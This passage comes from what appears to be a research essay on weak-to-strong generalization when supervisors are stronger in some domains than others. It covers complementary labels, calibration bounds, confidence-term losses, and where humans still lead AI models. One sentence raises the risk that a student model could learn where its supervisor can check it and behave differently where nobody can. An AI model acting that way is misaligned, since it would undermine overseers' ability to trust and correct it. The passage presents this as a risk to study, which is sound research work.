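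Let A be the model's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels that the model avoids, meaning that it did not choose the excluded option. If the model is right, it always avoids the excluded option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the excluded option is equally likely to be any of them. It therefore avoids the label with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Together, this gives

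q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the model avoids the excluded one 90% of the time. Its accuracy is then 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. Over 1,000 questions, it would choose the excluded option 100 times. When the model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that its answer is the excluded option, so it must have made about 300 errors.

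Multiplying by three also multiplies the noise. To get the same precision as with ordinary labels, the researcher needs more complementary ones by a factor of

1 + (K − 2)/A

which is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.9, in the example. With 1,000 complementary labels, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 ordinary labels. The factor grows quickly with more options and a less accurate model. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

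If the researcher only wants to score one model, she can use the same specialists more efficiently by asking the one responsible for the option the model chose. A yes means the model is right and a no means it is wrong, so each reply is worth a full ordinary label. When she picks specialists at random, 1,000 replies consist of about 250 ordinary and 750 complementary labels, which together are worth about 444 ordinary labels in the example. But labels collected this way don't depend on any model's answers, so she can reuse them to compare many models or to train a student.

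The estimate also depends on which wrong option people exclude. Yin and colleagues warn against asking people for the most plausible wrong answer, because a model's errors also tend to be plausible. The model would then choose excluded options too often, and the estimate of its accuracy would be too low.

Mistakes by specialists have a similar effect. Suppose specialists never accept a wrong option but fail to recognise the right one 10% of the time. The estimate from complementary labels in the example would then fall from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for noisy and biased complementary labels but did not use them in their experiments.

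### Simulated specialists in finance, medicine and agent design

Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists in all of these experiments, using datasets with known answers to generate the replies that perfect specialists would have given. In the finance test, the model had to assign Japanese company reports to one of 16 industries, each representing a sector analyst. In the medical test, it had to assign research paper abstracts to disease categories. Each question with a known answer yielded one ordinary label and a complementary label for every wrong option. The table gives the model's estimated accuracy and the average standard deviation of the estimate.

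| Labels used | Finance, 3,269 reports | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 70.4% ± 1.0 |
| Complementary only | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 68.8% ± 1.1 |
| Both, weighted by precision | 22.6% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

The complementary labels gave a useful estimate in medicine and a rough one in finance, as the formula predicts. The finance test had 15 complementary labels for each ordinary one, but at an accuracy of 22%, it would take about 65 to match the precision of one ordinary label. On the original finance dataset, which has only 496 reports, the estimate from complementary labels alone was practically useless because its standard deviation was more than 16 points. Combining both kinds of label gave the most precise estimate in both tests in the table.

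These results confirm the statistics, but they don't measure how well specialists would do the job. A cardiologist and an oncologist might both say yes to an abstract about heart surgery for a cancer patient, whereas the simulated specialists never disagree. Real specialists might also refuse to rule anything out when there is little evidence.

The last experiment used the labels to guide an automated search for better AI workflows. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, repeatedly had a language model write new sequences of prompts and kept the ones that scored well. Yin and colleagues replaced the usual accuracy score with one based on complementary labels for 88 to 120 questions per task. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on graduate-level science, mathematics and the medical abstracts. On the science questions, the best workflow from each program scored 47.2%.

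The search was noisy, however. Yin and colleagues ran it once with the raw share q as the score and once with the accuracy estimate, and reported the better result. On medical abstracts, ADAS reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the estimate. On the science questions, q was better by almost 5 points. They attribute the differences to the estimate's larger variance. But the estimate increases linearly with q, so both scores always rank workflows in the same order when the labels are the same. The differences must have come from chance or from the effect of the scores' size on the programs. Either would make the advantage over hand-designed workflows less certain.

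The search also changed only the prompts and how they fit together, not the language model's weights. A weak-to-strong experiment would train a student on the exclusions, for instance by penalising any probability it gives to an excluded option. Yin and colleagues suggest a practical setting where this kind of supervision already exists. When a large software service fails and nobody knows why, the engineers responsible for each part can often say that the fault isn't in theirs.

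A researcher could test real specialists on past failures of this kind whose causes are now known. Each engineer would judge her own component and some she doesn't work on. The share of real faults she wrongly rules out in her own component would show how much to correct the accuracy estimate. The same share for other components would show whether specialists are needed at all.

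## What an uneven gap can reveal that a uniform one hides

An uneven experiment takes more work than a uniform one because it needs specialist supervisors, extra controls and larger test sets. The extra work is justified only if the experiment answers questions that a uniform one can't. It might answer four such questions: whether good labels in one domain improve the student in another, whether the student learns where to trust its supervisor, whether the ranking of training methods changes, and whether the student behaves differently where nobody can check its work.

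No published study appears to have compared an uneven supervisor with its matched control across domains, so the answers are still mostly predictions. In the closest test, Burns and colleagues gave students artificial labels with equal error rates, but those errors did not follow domains. The standard experiments also couldn't have detected any influence of one domain on another, because Burns and colleagues, and later Goel and colleagues, trained a separate student for each dataset. No student learned from good labels on one subject and poor labels on another.

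### Do good labels in one domain help in another?

Suppose a student trains on medicine, law and programming together, with labels that are about equally good in all three. If its programming improves, the cause could be the programming labels, the labels in the other two domains, or knowledge it already had. An uneven experiment can vary one of these at a time. For example, a researcher could give two students the same poor programming labels, along with medical labels that are 90% correct for one student and 45% correct for the other. If the first student is better at programming, the better medical labels must have helped.

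A third student could be trained on the good medical labels and no programming labels. If it is better at programming than the first student, the poor labels were worse than none, and the supervisor should have abstained outside its field.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the most relevant theory, which distinguishes two ways for a student to outperform its teacher. In pseudolabel correction, the student gets items right that the teacher mislabelled. In coverage expansion, it does well on items that the teacher didn't label.

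Both depend on neighbours, which for text could be paraphrases. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, and the student tends to give paraphrases the same answer, it can't copy the wrong label without getting the paraphrases wrong too. A set A is well connected to a set B if every sizeable group U within B has enough neighbours in A:

share of A that neighbours U > c × (U's share of B)

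The constant c measures how well connected the sets are. For pseudolabel correction, A is the wrongly labelled items and B the correctly labelled ones. If the student always answers neighbours alike, then

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

where α is the share of wrong labels. A perfect student would disagree with exactly the wrong labels, so the right-hand side would be α(2 − 3c/2). This is below α only if c is greater than 2/3. The theory therefore promises an improvement on the labels only when the wrong and right ones are closely connected.

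For items without labels, the corresponding bound (ignoring very small groups of items) is

student's error ≤ (e − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))

where e is the student's disagreement with the labels it did see. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 12% of them. If c is 0.8, its error on the unlabelled items is at most 6%. If c is 0.2, the limit is 62%, which is worse than guessing on a yes/no question and so guarantees nothing.

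Medical questions have few neighbours among programming questions, especially if the researcher has chosen domains that share little content, as the protocol for small experts recommends. The theory therefore neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between them. It also assumes that fewer than half the labels in each class are wrong, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will correct the errors of a supervisor that is 45% accurate in programming.

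Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews with a crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained language model's representation of the text. The student's errors below are the worst of five runs.

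| True class | Wrong labels | Student's error where the teacher gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student did much better than guessing on the unlabelled reviews in both classes, so coverage expansion occurred. But it corrected the teacher only on negative reviews, where the labels were already good. The measured connection was also closer there (c = 0.85, compared with 0.50 for positive reviews), as the theory requires.

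Good labels for negative film reviews did not appear to help the student with positive ones. However, the two classes are not separate domains, since a bias towards one answer would lower the student's error in one class and raise it in the other. The teacher mislabelled many more positive reviews than negative ones, which may have taught the student to answer "negative" too often.

The student's representation also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could fit the labels perfectly by looking for "incredible" and "horrible", and would learn nothing about reviews that contain neither word. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) reports both correction and coverage expansion in a language model that learns from a teacher whose prompt includes worked examples.

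Tests of transfer from easy to hard tasks give a better idea of how far coverage expansion reaches. They train a model only on correct answers to easy questions, then test it on hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a difficulty rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, the models did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

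Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the question in finer detail in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Earlier papers had reached different conclusions about whether easy or hard training data works better, and most of them relied at least partly on human judgements of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues instead used the recorded answers of thousands of language models to rate the questions in six datasets. Their statistical model gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. They sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

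Training on one difficulty level helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and when the gap was large, some models did worse than before training. This held broadly for seven models from the Qwen and Llama families. No single training level, easy or hard, produced consistent gains across the whole range.

The same study found little correlation between what people and models find difficult. In one mathematics dataset, questions with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a correlation of 0.49), but not in another (−0.08). This low correlation could help human supervisors a little. If the questions people can label well are spread over all levels of difficulty for the model, the model doesn't have to generalize from questions it finds easy to ones it finds hard. It would still have to generalize from one subject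 to another.

Transfer between subjects is probably harder than transfer between levels of difficulty. In the planning tasks studied in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy tasks improved results on hard ones for every training method except plain fine-tuning, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. Transferring the same procedure to a different representation was harder. Medicine and programming differ in content as well as representation, so transfer between them may be harder still.

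Good labels in one domain therefore probably do little for another, except where the domains share a skill or a task format. For instance, a student might learn from the medical labels what kind of judgement to make, and apply that to programming. Comparing the two students with identical programming labels would show whether this happens.

### Does the student know where to trust its supervisor?

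If a supervisor is equally reliable in every domain, the student can reasonably trust it equally everywhere. A uniform experiment therefore can't distinguish a student that has learned where its supervisor is reliable from one that defers to it equally on every subject. If the supervisor is more reliable in medicine than in programming, the second student would defer too little in medicine and too much in programming.

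The researcher can measure the student's trust in the supervisor on test items where the two gave different answers before training. She records how often the trained student gives the supervisor's answer. If it does so on 70% of these items in medicine and 20% in programming, rather than 45% in both, its trust varies with the domain. She would compare these rates with those of a student trained by the matched control, because medical labels may be easier to learn for other reasons.

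The rates could still differ even if the student has learned nothing about the supervisor's reliability. Correct labels follow rules that the student can learn, whereas many wrong ones don't, so the student may reproduce more medical labels for that reason alone. A stricter test would plant the same 200 wrong medical labels in two training sets. In one set, the other medical labels come from a medical expert and are nearly all correct. In the other, they come from a programming expert and are often wrong. If the student trained on the first set reproduces more of the planted errors, it has learned to rely on its supervisor's medical labels.

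The supervisor's probabilities could also reveal where it is reliable. A student given probabilities of 0.95 in medicine and 0.55 in programming doesn't have to infer which subjects the supervisor is reliable in. It therefore matters that the supervisor is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student's calibration can't stray too far from its supervisor's unless their probabilities differ. For yes/no questions, their bound becomes

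|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

The calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and d is the average divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's. If d is 0, the student has the same calibration error as the supervisor. Otherwise, the bound is loose, because a divergence of 0.01 allows the two errors to differ by 10 percentage points, and 0.1 allows 31 points.

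Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should avoid combining a badly calibrated supervisor with a student that imitates it too closely. They tested small GPT-2 and Pythia models on predicting which of two answers people would find less harmful. More capable students tended to be worse calibrated. As the supervisors became more capable, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. These results are averages over one dataset, so they don't show whether a student would be more confident where its supervisor is stronger.

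Averaging across domains can completely hide miscalibration. Suppose a supervisor is right on 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones, with equally many of each, and always states 70% confidence. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it appears calibrated. But it is underconfident by 20 points in medicine and overconfident by 20 in law, and a student that matches its probabilities will be too. The bound applies to any set of items, so a researcher can and should check calibration in each domain separately.

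Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, and tried keeping only the 5 to 20% of labels in each class with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached about 70 to 80%. With an uneven supervisor, filtering might help in the weak domains but discard good labels in the strong one, so the average effect across domains wouldn't show whether to filter in any one of them.

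A researcher can test whether the student needs the supervisor's confidence by rounding the labels to plain answers. The student then has to compare the labels with its own predictions. This works well in subjects where the student is strong, but in the supervisor's strong domain, the student may treat a correct label as a mistake when its own prediction is wrong.

Li and Cai's coin-flip example shows how serious the ambiguity can be. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 higher than the supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other, although the labels are the same in both. Real students also have knowledge from pretraining, but that knowledge is weakest where an uneven supervisor's labels are most useful.

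The evidence suggests that students rely more on their own knowledge than on any assessment of the supervisor. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students did better on examples that only the ceiling model got right than on examples that only the supervisor got right. In the original weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. Both results fit students that follow their own beliefs, but neither shows what such students would do with a supervisor that is much better in one domain than another.

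### Do training methods change rank?

If students already rely heavily on their own knowledge, encouraging them to do so even more could be harmful where the supervisor knows better. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the usual loss does just that. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, f_w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student's probability is close to the target. The weight α (not the error rate from the previous subsection) rises over the first fifth of training from 0 to its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The rounding cutoff makes half of each batch count as yes, which suits tasks where both answers are equally common.

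The formula amounts to training the student on a mixed target:

target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x)

Suppose the right answer to two questions is yes, and α is 0.75. On the first, the supervisor is wrong and gives yes a probability of 0.2, while the student is confident and right. The target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Without the confidence term it would be 0.20, so the term protects the student from the supervisor's mistake. On the second question, the supervisor is right and gives yes a probability of 0.9, while the student is confidently wrong. The target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or about 0.23. Without the term it would be 0.90, so here the term reinforces the student's mistake.

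Once α exceeds 0.5, the target favours the student's current answer, however confident the supervisor is. A supervisor that is 90% confident in a different answer can shift the target to that answer only while α is below 0.44, which is roughly the first 12% of training for the largest students. Later in training, the supervisor's label on a question can't change the student's answer to it, though labels on related questions may.

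The results of Burns and colleagues fit this account. The term raised PGR by a large amount when the largest student was trained by the smallest supervisor, where the student was probably right in most disagreements. It mainly made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training, and it could also do harm when the gap was small. Nobody has tested it on a gap that is negative in some domains, but the trend suggests that it would do worse than plain training there.

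A simplified calculation shows what an average could hide. Suppose the student starts with 80% accuracy on yes/no questions in two domains, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. When the two disagree, plain training makes the student side with the supervisor 60% of the time, and the confidence term reduces this to 20%. An uneven supervisor is 90% accurate in one domain and 60% in the other, and its matched control is 75% accurate in both.

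| Method | Supervisor 90% accurate | Supervisor 60% accurate | Average under uneven supervisor | Average under matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86% | 68% | 77% | 77% |
| Confidence term | 82% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Always keep the student's own answer | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follow whichever is better in the domain | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |

The confidence term beats plain training by 2 points on average with either supervisor. But in the domain where the supervisor leads, plain training wins by 4 points. Someone who saw only the averages would choose the confidence term for both domains.

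The last two rows matter more for comparing methods. A method that learns whether to follow the supervisor or the student in each domain scores 85% under the uneven supervisor, but under the matched control it scores no better than a method that ignores the supervisor. Researchers who run only the uniform experiment therefore have no reason to develop the better method, and may prefer methods that mainly preserve the student's existing answers. The figures are invented, so this is a prediction about what real comparisons would show.

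Some evidence suggests that the ranking of methods depends on the kind of errors in the labels. In Burns and colleagues' experiments with equally accurate artificial labels, how well the methods worked depended on which labels were wrong. Rankings also vary between tasks. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each on the previous one's labels, worked well on chess puzzles, only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. These differences make it plausible that an uneven supervisor would change the ranking, but they don't show that unevenness itself would cause the change.

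Refinement methods also replace the supervisor's answers with the student's. In label refinement, the strong model reads some weak labels in its prompt, writes new answers, and trains on those. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that in their setting both this method and direct training on weak labels leave an error that more data can't remove.

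They assume that the strong model has several ways of answering, called concepts, and that the weak labels help it choose between them. The distribution of refined answers is

refined answers to x = Σ over concepts k of p(answer | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where q̂ is the model's estimate of how likely each concept is. For example, suppose a model knows both a hospital's treatment rules and a textbook's, and the weak labels are meant to show that it should use the hospital's. If it gives the hospital's rules a probability of 0.9 after reading the labels, it will write a tenth of its new answers by the textbook. More answers written in the same way will contain the same share of mistakes.

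In Somerstep and colleagues' own test on school mathematics problems, refinement did worse than training on answers from a more capable model. They describe another procedure that would, in theory, recover the right answers by undoing the confusion between concepts, but they consider it too idealised to be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

Their setting may even favour refinement when the supervisor is uneven, because it assumes that the student can already answer under every concept and only needs to pick the right one. If the student has never learned the hospital's rules, it can't produce them by choosing among its existing concepts. Refinement could still work if the student can infer the rules from the labels in its prompt. Otherwise, it is likely to fail where the confidence term fails, because it replaces labels the student needed with the student's existing answers.

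Methods that teach the student where its supervisor is reliable carry a risk, because the student could use that knowledge to behave differently where nobody can check it. An uneven experiment includes both well-checked and poorly checked domains, so researchers could compare the student's behaviour in the two. They would have to distinguish a change in behaviour from a lack of skill.

### Could uniform experiments predict all of this?

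A sceptic could accept most of these predictions and still see no need for uneven supervisors. In the invented comparison of methods, the score in each domain depended only on the supervisor's accuracy there, so two uniform experiments, one at 90% and one at 60%, would have given the same scores. If real students behave this way, researchers can run uniform experiments at many gap sizes, plot the student's score against the supervisor's, and read off the result for any gap profile.

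These experiments would have to include supervisors that perform above the student's ceiling, which researchers normally avoid. But each experiment could use a single domain, without specialists or matched controls. The curve would show where the confidence term goes from helping to doing harm.

The simplest form of the sceptic's argument relies too heavily on gap size. If one of Li and Cai's linear students would have an error of 2 after training on correct labels, training it with a supervisor whose error is 5 can give it an error anywhere from 2 to 7, so a curve based on accuracy alone could be badly wrong.

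The sceptic can reply that researchers could train one student on the uneven supervisor's medical labels and another on its programming labels, instead of using a general curve. Each student would then see the same errors as in the uneven experiment, as well as the same error rate. If a single student trained on both domains gets the same scores as these two, the uneven experiment has added nothing.

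The argument fails only if the domains interact, which means that the labels in one domain change the student's score in another. In symbols, the sceptic assumes that

programming score = f(programming labels)

while an interaction would mean that

programming score = f(programming labels, medical labels)

The researcher can test this directly by comparing the two students that have the same programming labels but different medical labels. Both train on the same questions for the same length of time, so only the medical labels can cause a consistent difference between their programming scores. If the scores are equal, the sceptic is right about programming. The researcher would then swap the two domains and repeat the comparison.

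One possible interaction is the transfer discussed above, in which good medical labels raise the programming score. The other is shared trust. Suppose that a student trained on one domain adjusts to its supervisor's reliability there. It sides with a 90% accurate supervisor in 90% of disagreements and with a 60% accurate one in 30%. A student trained on both domains may notice only that the supervisor is fairly reliable overall, and side with it in 60% of disagreements everywhere. With the same starting accuracy as before, the scores would be:

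| Training | Supervisor 90% accurate | Supervisor 60% accurate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate student for each domain | 89% | 74% | 81.5% |
| One student for both domains | 86% | 68% | 77% |

The first row gives the scores that uniform experiments would predict, and the second gives those the uneven experiment would produce. The student loses 3 points in medicine because poor programming labels have made it rely too little on the medical labels, and 6 in programming because good medical labels have made it rely too much on the programming labels. Shared trust lowers both scores, whereas transfer would raise the programming score above the prediction. The two effects could cancel out in programming, but the loss in medicine would remain unless transfer happened there too.

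Effects of this size are easy to miss. With 1,000 test questions per domain and scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two students is about 2 points. Using 4,000 questions would halve that error, but the researcher would also need several training runs to rule out the effect of the random seed.

Shared trust seems the more likely of the two interactions, because a tendency to imitate the supervisor could apply to any subject, while knowledge of medicine has little to do with programming. Even within one dataset, transfer between levels of difficulty fades quickly. Possibly neither interaction occurs, because a large model can easily tell a medical question from a programming question and may learn to treat the supervisor's labels differently in each.

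## How well a built-in advantage matches a human one

The experiments use small models to supervise large ones. If they find that poor programming labels make a student rely less on good medical labels, that result would apply to human supervisors only if the supervising model's advantage resembles one that people have over AI. People lost several of those advantages in 2026.

### Where people still seem to be ahead

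Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the evidence and list areas where models are weak: reliability on long tasks, novel problems, knowing when one is wrong, learning from few examples, and physical action. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, give an overlapping list. They argue that abilities such as monitoring one's own work leave few traces in the text used for training, so models learn them poorly. Much of the evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* dates from 2023 to 2025, so each item needs checking against newer results.

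For long tasks, Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on research engineering. AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Models have since become capable of much longer tasks. Mineault and colleagues note that GPT-4 completed half of the tasks that take a person 4 minutes, while Claude Mythos completed half of those that take 16 hours. They therefore look at how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, using the ratio

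t₈₀ / t₅₀

where t₈₀ is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time and t₅₀ the length it completes half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute, the ratio is about 0.32. For models since GPT-4 it has stayed near 0.2, and for people it is 0.04.

A simple curve that fits these ratios is success = 2^(−(t/t₅₀)^k). On tasks ten times as long as t₅₀, people would then succeed 21% of the time and models 3%. On tasks a tenth as long, people would succeed 73% of the time and models 87%. So the human advantage is on very long tasks, and a model with a much longer t₅₀ could still be ahead at every length that matters in practice. Models are still unreliable on shorter work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five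 attempts. That figure comes from OpenAI, with no human score for comparison.

The evidence that language models misjudge their limits is stronger than the evidence that human experts know theirs. Margondai and colleagues cite studies in which language models stated confidence of 80 to 100% whether or not they were right. They also say that human experts typically know where their competence ends, but cite no study for it. Bowman and colleagues found that participants working alone were on average about as confident as they were accurate, which gives the claim some support, but an average like that can hide large errors in both directions.

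Learning on the job looks like a more secure human advantage. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Updating a deployed model also tends to make it forget older material. Developers partly get around this by letting a model keep notes between attempts. Notes from a few practice runs narrow the gap, but they are unlikely to equal months of experience in one job.

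Physical skill is probably the clearest advantage humans still have over models. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The best completed 61 of its 100 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. Structured settings are easier. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives a 96% success rate for a Google system that sorts parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. A text experiment can't include dexterity, but it can provide what people learn with their hands as privileged information, such as a doctor's findings from examining a patient.

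### How fast an advantage expires

Novel problems seem a less safe choice now than they did in the spring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

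That figure is for the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. With an adapter that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%, so the human lead on ARC-AGI-3 falls from 37 points to almost nothing. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, both from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown that Sol's score also tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. Anyone who measures a gap profile should therefore test the student with the tools and memory it will have in use.

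Changes like these quickly make reviews out of date. Margondai and colleagues present the previous benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-2, as a more durable human advantage, because the best commercial systems were still far behind people at the end of 2025. By December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) had reported that the winner of that year's contest scored 91.25% on it, up from 24.03% the year before. Models had also caught up quickly on an earlier set of graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates scored 65% on it in late 2023, when the best model scored 39%, and models passed the experts within about a year.

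A researcher who copies the human lead of one particular month may find that it has gone before she publishes. She would do better to make the size of the lead something she varies. Suppose the supervisor scores 80 in its strong domain, and she trains three students whose strong ceilings there are 70, 80 and 90. The entries in the gap profile are −10, 0 and 10. A method that always makes the student follow the supervisor in that domain will help the weakest student and may hold back the strongest. A method that adjusts to the supervisor's actual reliability should do well with all three. (In the middle case the advantage retained has a denominator of zero, so she should compare the plain scores.)

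An experimenter can also choose a supervisor advantage that should last as models improve. Larger models learn more of what people have written and reason better, so a supervisor's lead in textbook knowledge or puzzle solving is likely to disappear. Pretraining can't teach a model what a doctor felt while physically examining a particular patient, but facts about a single case are also the hardest to pass on through labels. The best candidates are private knowledge that applies to many cases, such as a hospital's own treatment rules or what a particular client wants.

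### Subjects or ways of working?

Most of the designs so far give the supervisor a subject in which it outperforms the student. But neither list of human strengths consists of subjects, and in some subjects people may no longer outperform models. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 304 published diagnostic cases in which an AI system was right 80 to 85.5% of the time and 21 physicians averaged 20%. The system's developer ran the comparison, and it was unfair to the physicians, who were generalists working on unusually hard cases without search engines or colleagues. Still, it may be hard to find a doctor who beats a strong model at medicine in general.

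Mineault and colleagues give an example in which the strength is a habit of checking one's work rather than knowledge of a subject. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess positions with mate in one move. The models could program the board and the draggable pieces, but most often they included illegal positions. Mineault and colleagues argue that a novice might struggle to program the board but would at least check that the application served its purpose. They expect newer models to fix this particular fault, which they use to illustrate the missing habit.

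A researcher could imitate the results of such a habit by giving a small supervisor a chess library that rejects illegal positions and having it judge applications that the student wrote. The supervisor's labels would resemble those of a person who checks, but the student might learn to avoid illegal chess positions without learning to check anything. To find out, the researcher could test the student on another kind of application, such as a crossword trainer in which some grids have no solution. If the student improves only on chess, it has learned about one domain, and the objection stands.

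Knowledge of what people want is easier to build into a supervisor. The supervisor could read a private brief about an invented client who dislikes jargon, wants to see costs before benefits and will not consider debt. It would then judge proposals written for her, and the student would have to infer her preferences from those judgements and apply them to new proposals. This advantage should last longer than most because the client decides what she wants, although a capable model could become good at guessing it. Where the labeller's preferences are the standard, the student should reproduce her judgements, even though such imitation is usually a concern. A method that strengthens the student's own opinions may then do harm.

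Some strengths can't be conveyed through labels. For example, marking short answers right or wrong can't show a student how to recover when a plan fails in the third week of a project. For such strengths, the objection is correct, and researchers would need tasks long enough for the strength to matter.

### Borders that nobody drew

When an experimenter trains a model to be a medical expert, she knows where its expertise ends because she chose the training material. People often don't know where their own expertise ends. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked people to complete short everyday scenarios. When told that some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew gets colder. Participants who saw a question again tended to repeat their mistakes and would even justify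 them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* concedes that the stories are somewhat ambiguous, but nobody asked to describe the limits of her own competence would have said that she could answer the question about coffee but not the one about stew.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, has a mathematical description of such ragged borders. His subject is an AI system whose users can't see where it is reliable, but the mathematics could equally describe a person. Questions lie along a line, and the system knows the answers at scattered points. Between two neighbouring known points a and b it has to interpolate, and the expected squared error at a question x is

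σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Suppose half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8. The average gap is 5, but a random question falls in a long gap 80% of the time, so the gap around it averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. A pretest that samples every topic equally, regardless of the topic's size, could therefore overestimate a supervisor in the same way. Doubling the number of known points halves the error, but 80% of questions still fall in the long gaps.

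A researcher can make the border between an artificial supervisor's strong and weak topics as ragged as a person's. She could train the supervisor on 60 of 100 medical topics, drawn at random, instead of on all of medicine, so that strong and weak topics lie side by side. She would then vary how much a student can learn about the border from the labels. One student gets the supervisor's calibrated probabilities, and another gets plain answers. For a third, she raises the supervisor's confidence on the 40 topics it never studied, to imitate a person who doesn't realise that she is guessing. All three students see the same answers. If only the first does well, its success depends on labels that show where the supervisor is weak, and the result probably won't carry over to people who misjudge themselves.

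### Do weak models fail the way people do?

The supervisor in most of these designs is a language model, which may share blind spots with its student that no person has. This is more worrying because Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, using recorded answers to two multiple-choice benchmarks, and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. They measured overlap with CAPA, which counts only the overlap beyond chance. The trend also appeared within individual subject categories and was stronger for models tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions accounted for little of it.

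The link between higher accuracy and more shared mistakes is a correlation among models of similar accuracy. The usual weak-to-strong experiment pairs a weak model with a strong one, so the link may matter more for uneven designs. Training a small model until it matches or beats the student in some domain brings the two to a similar accuracy there. If the trend applies to models trained this way, high accuracy in that domain would come with more shared mistakes.

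Recent comparisons of models with people have produced mixed results. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to 400 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the series. The difficulty of a puzzle for people correlated only weakly with its difficulty for models (rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.34). Correlations among the four model configurations were higher (0.49 to 0.82), though three of the four were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort.

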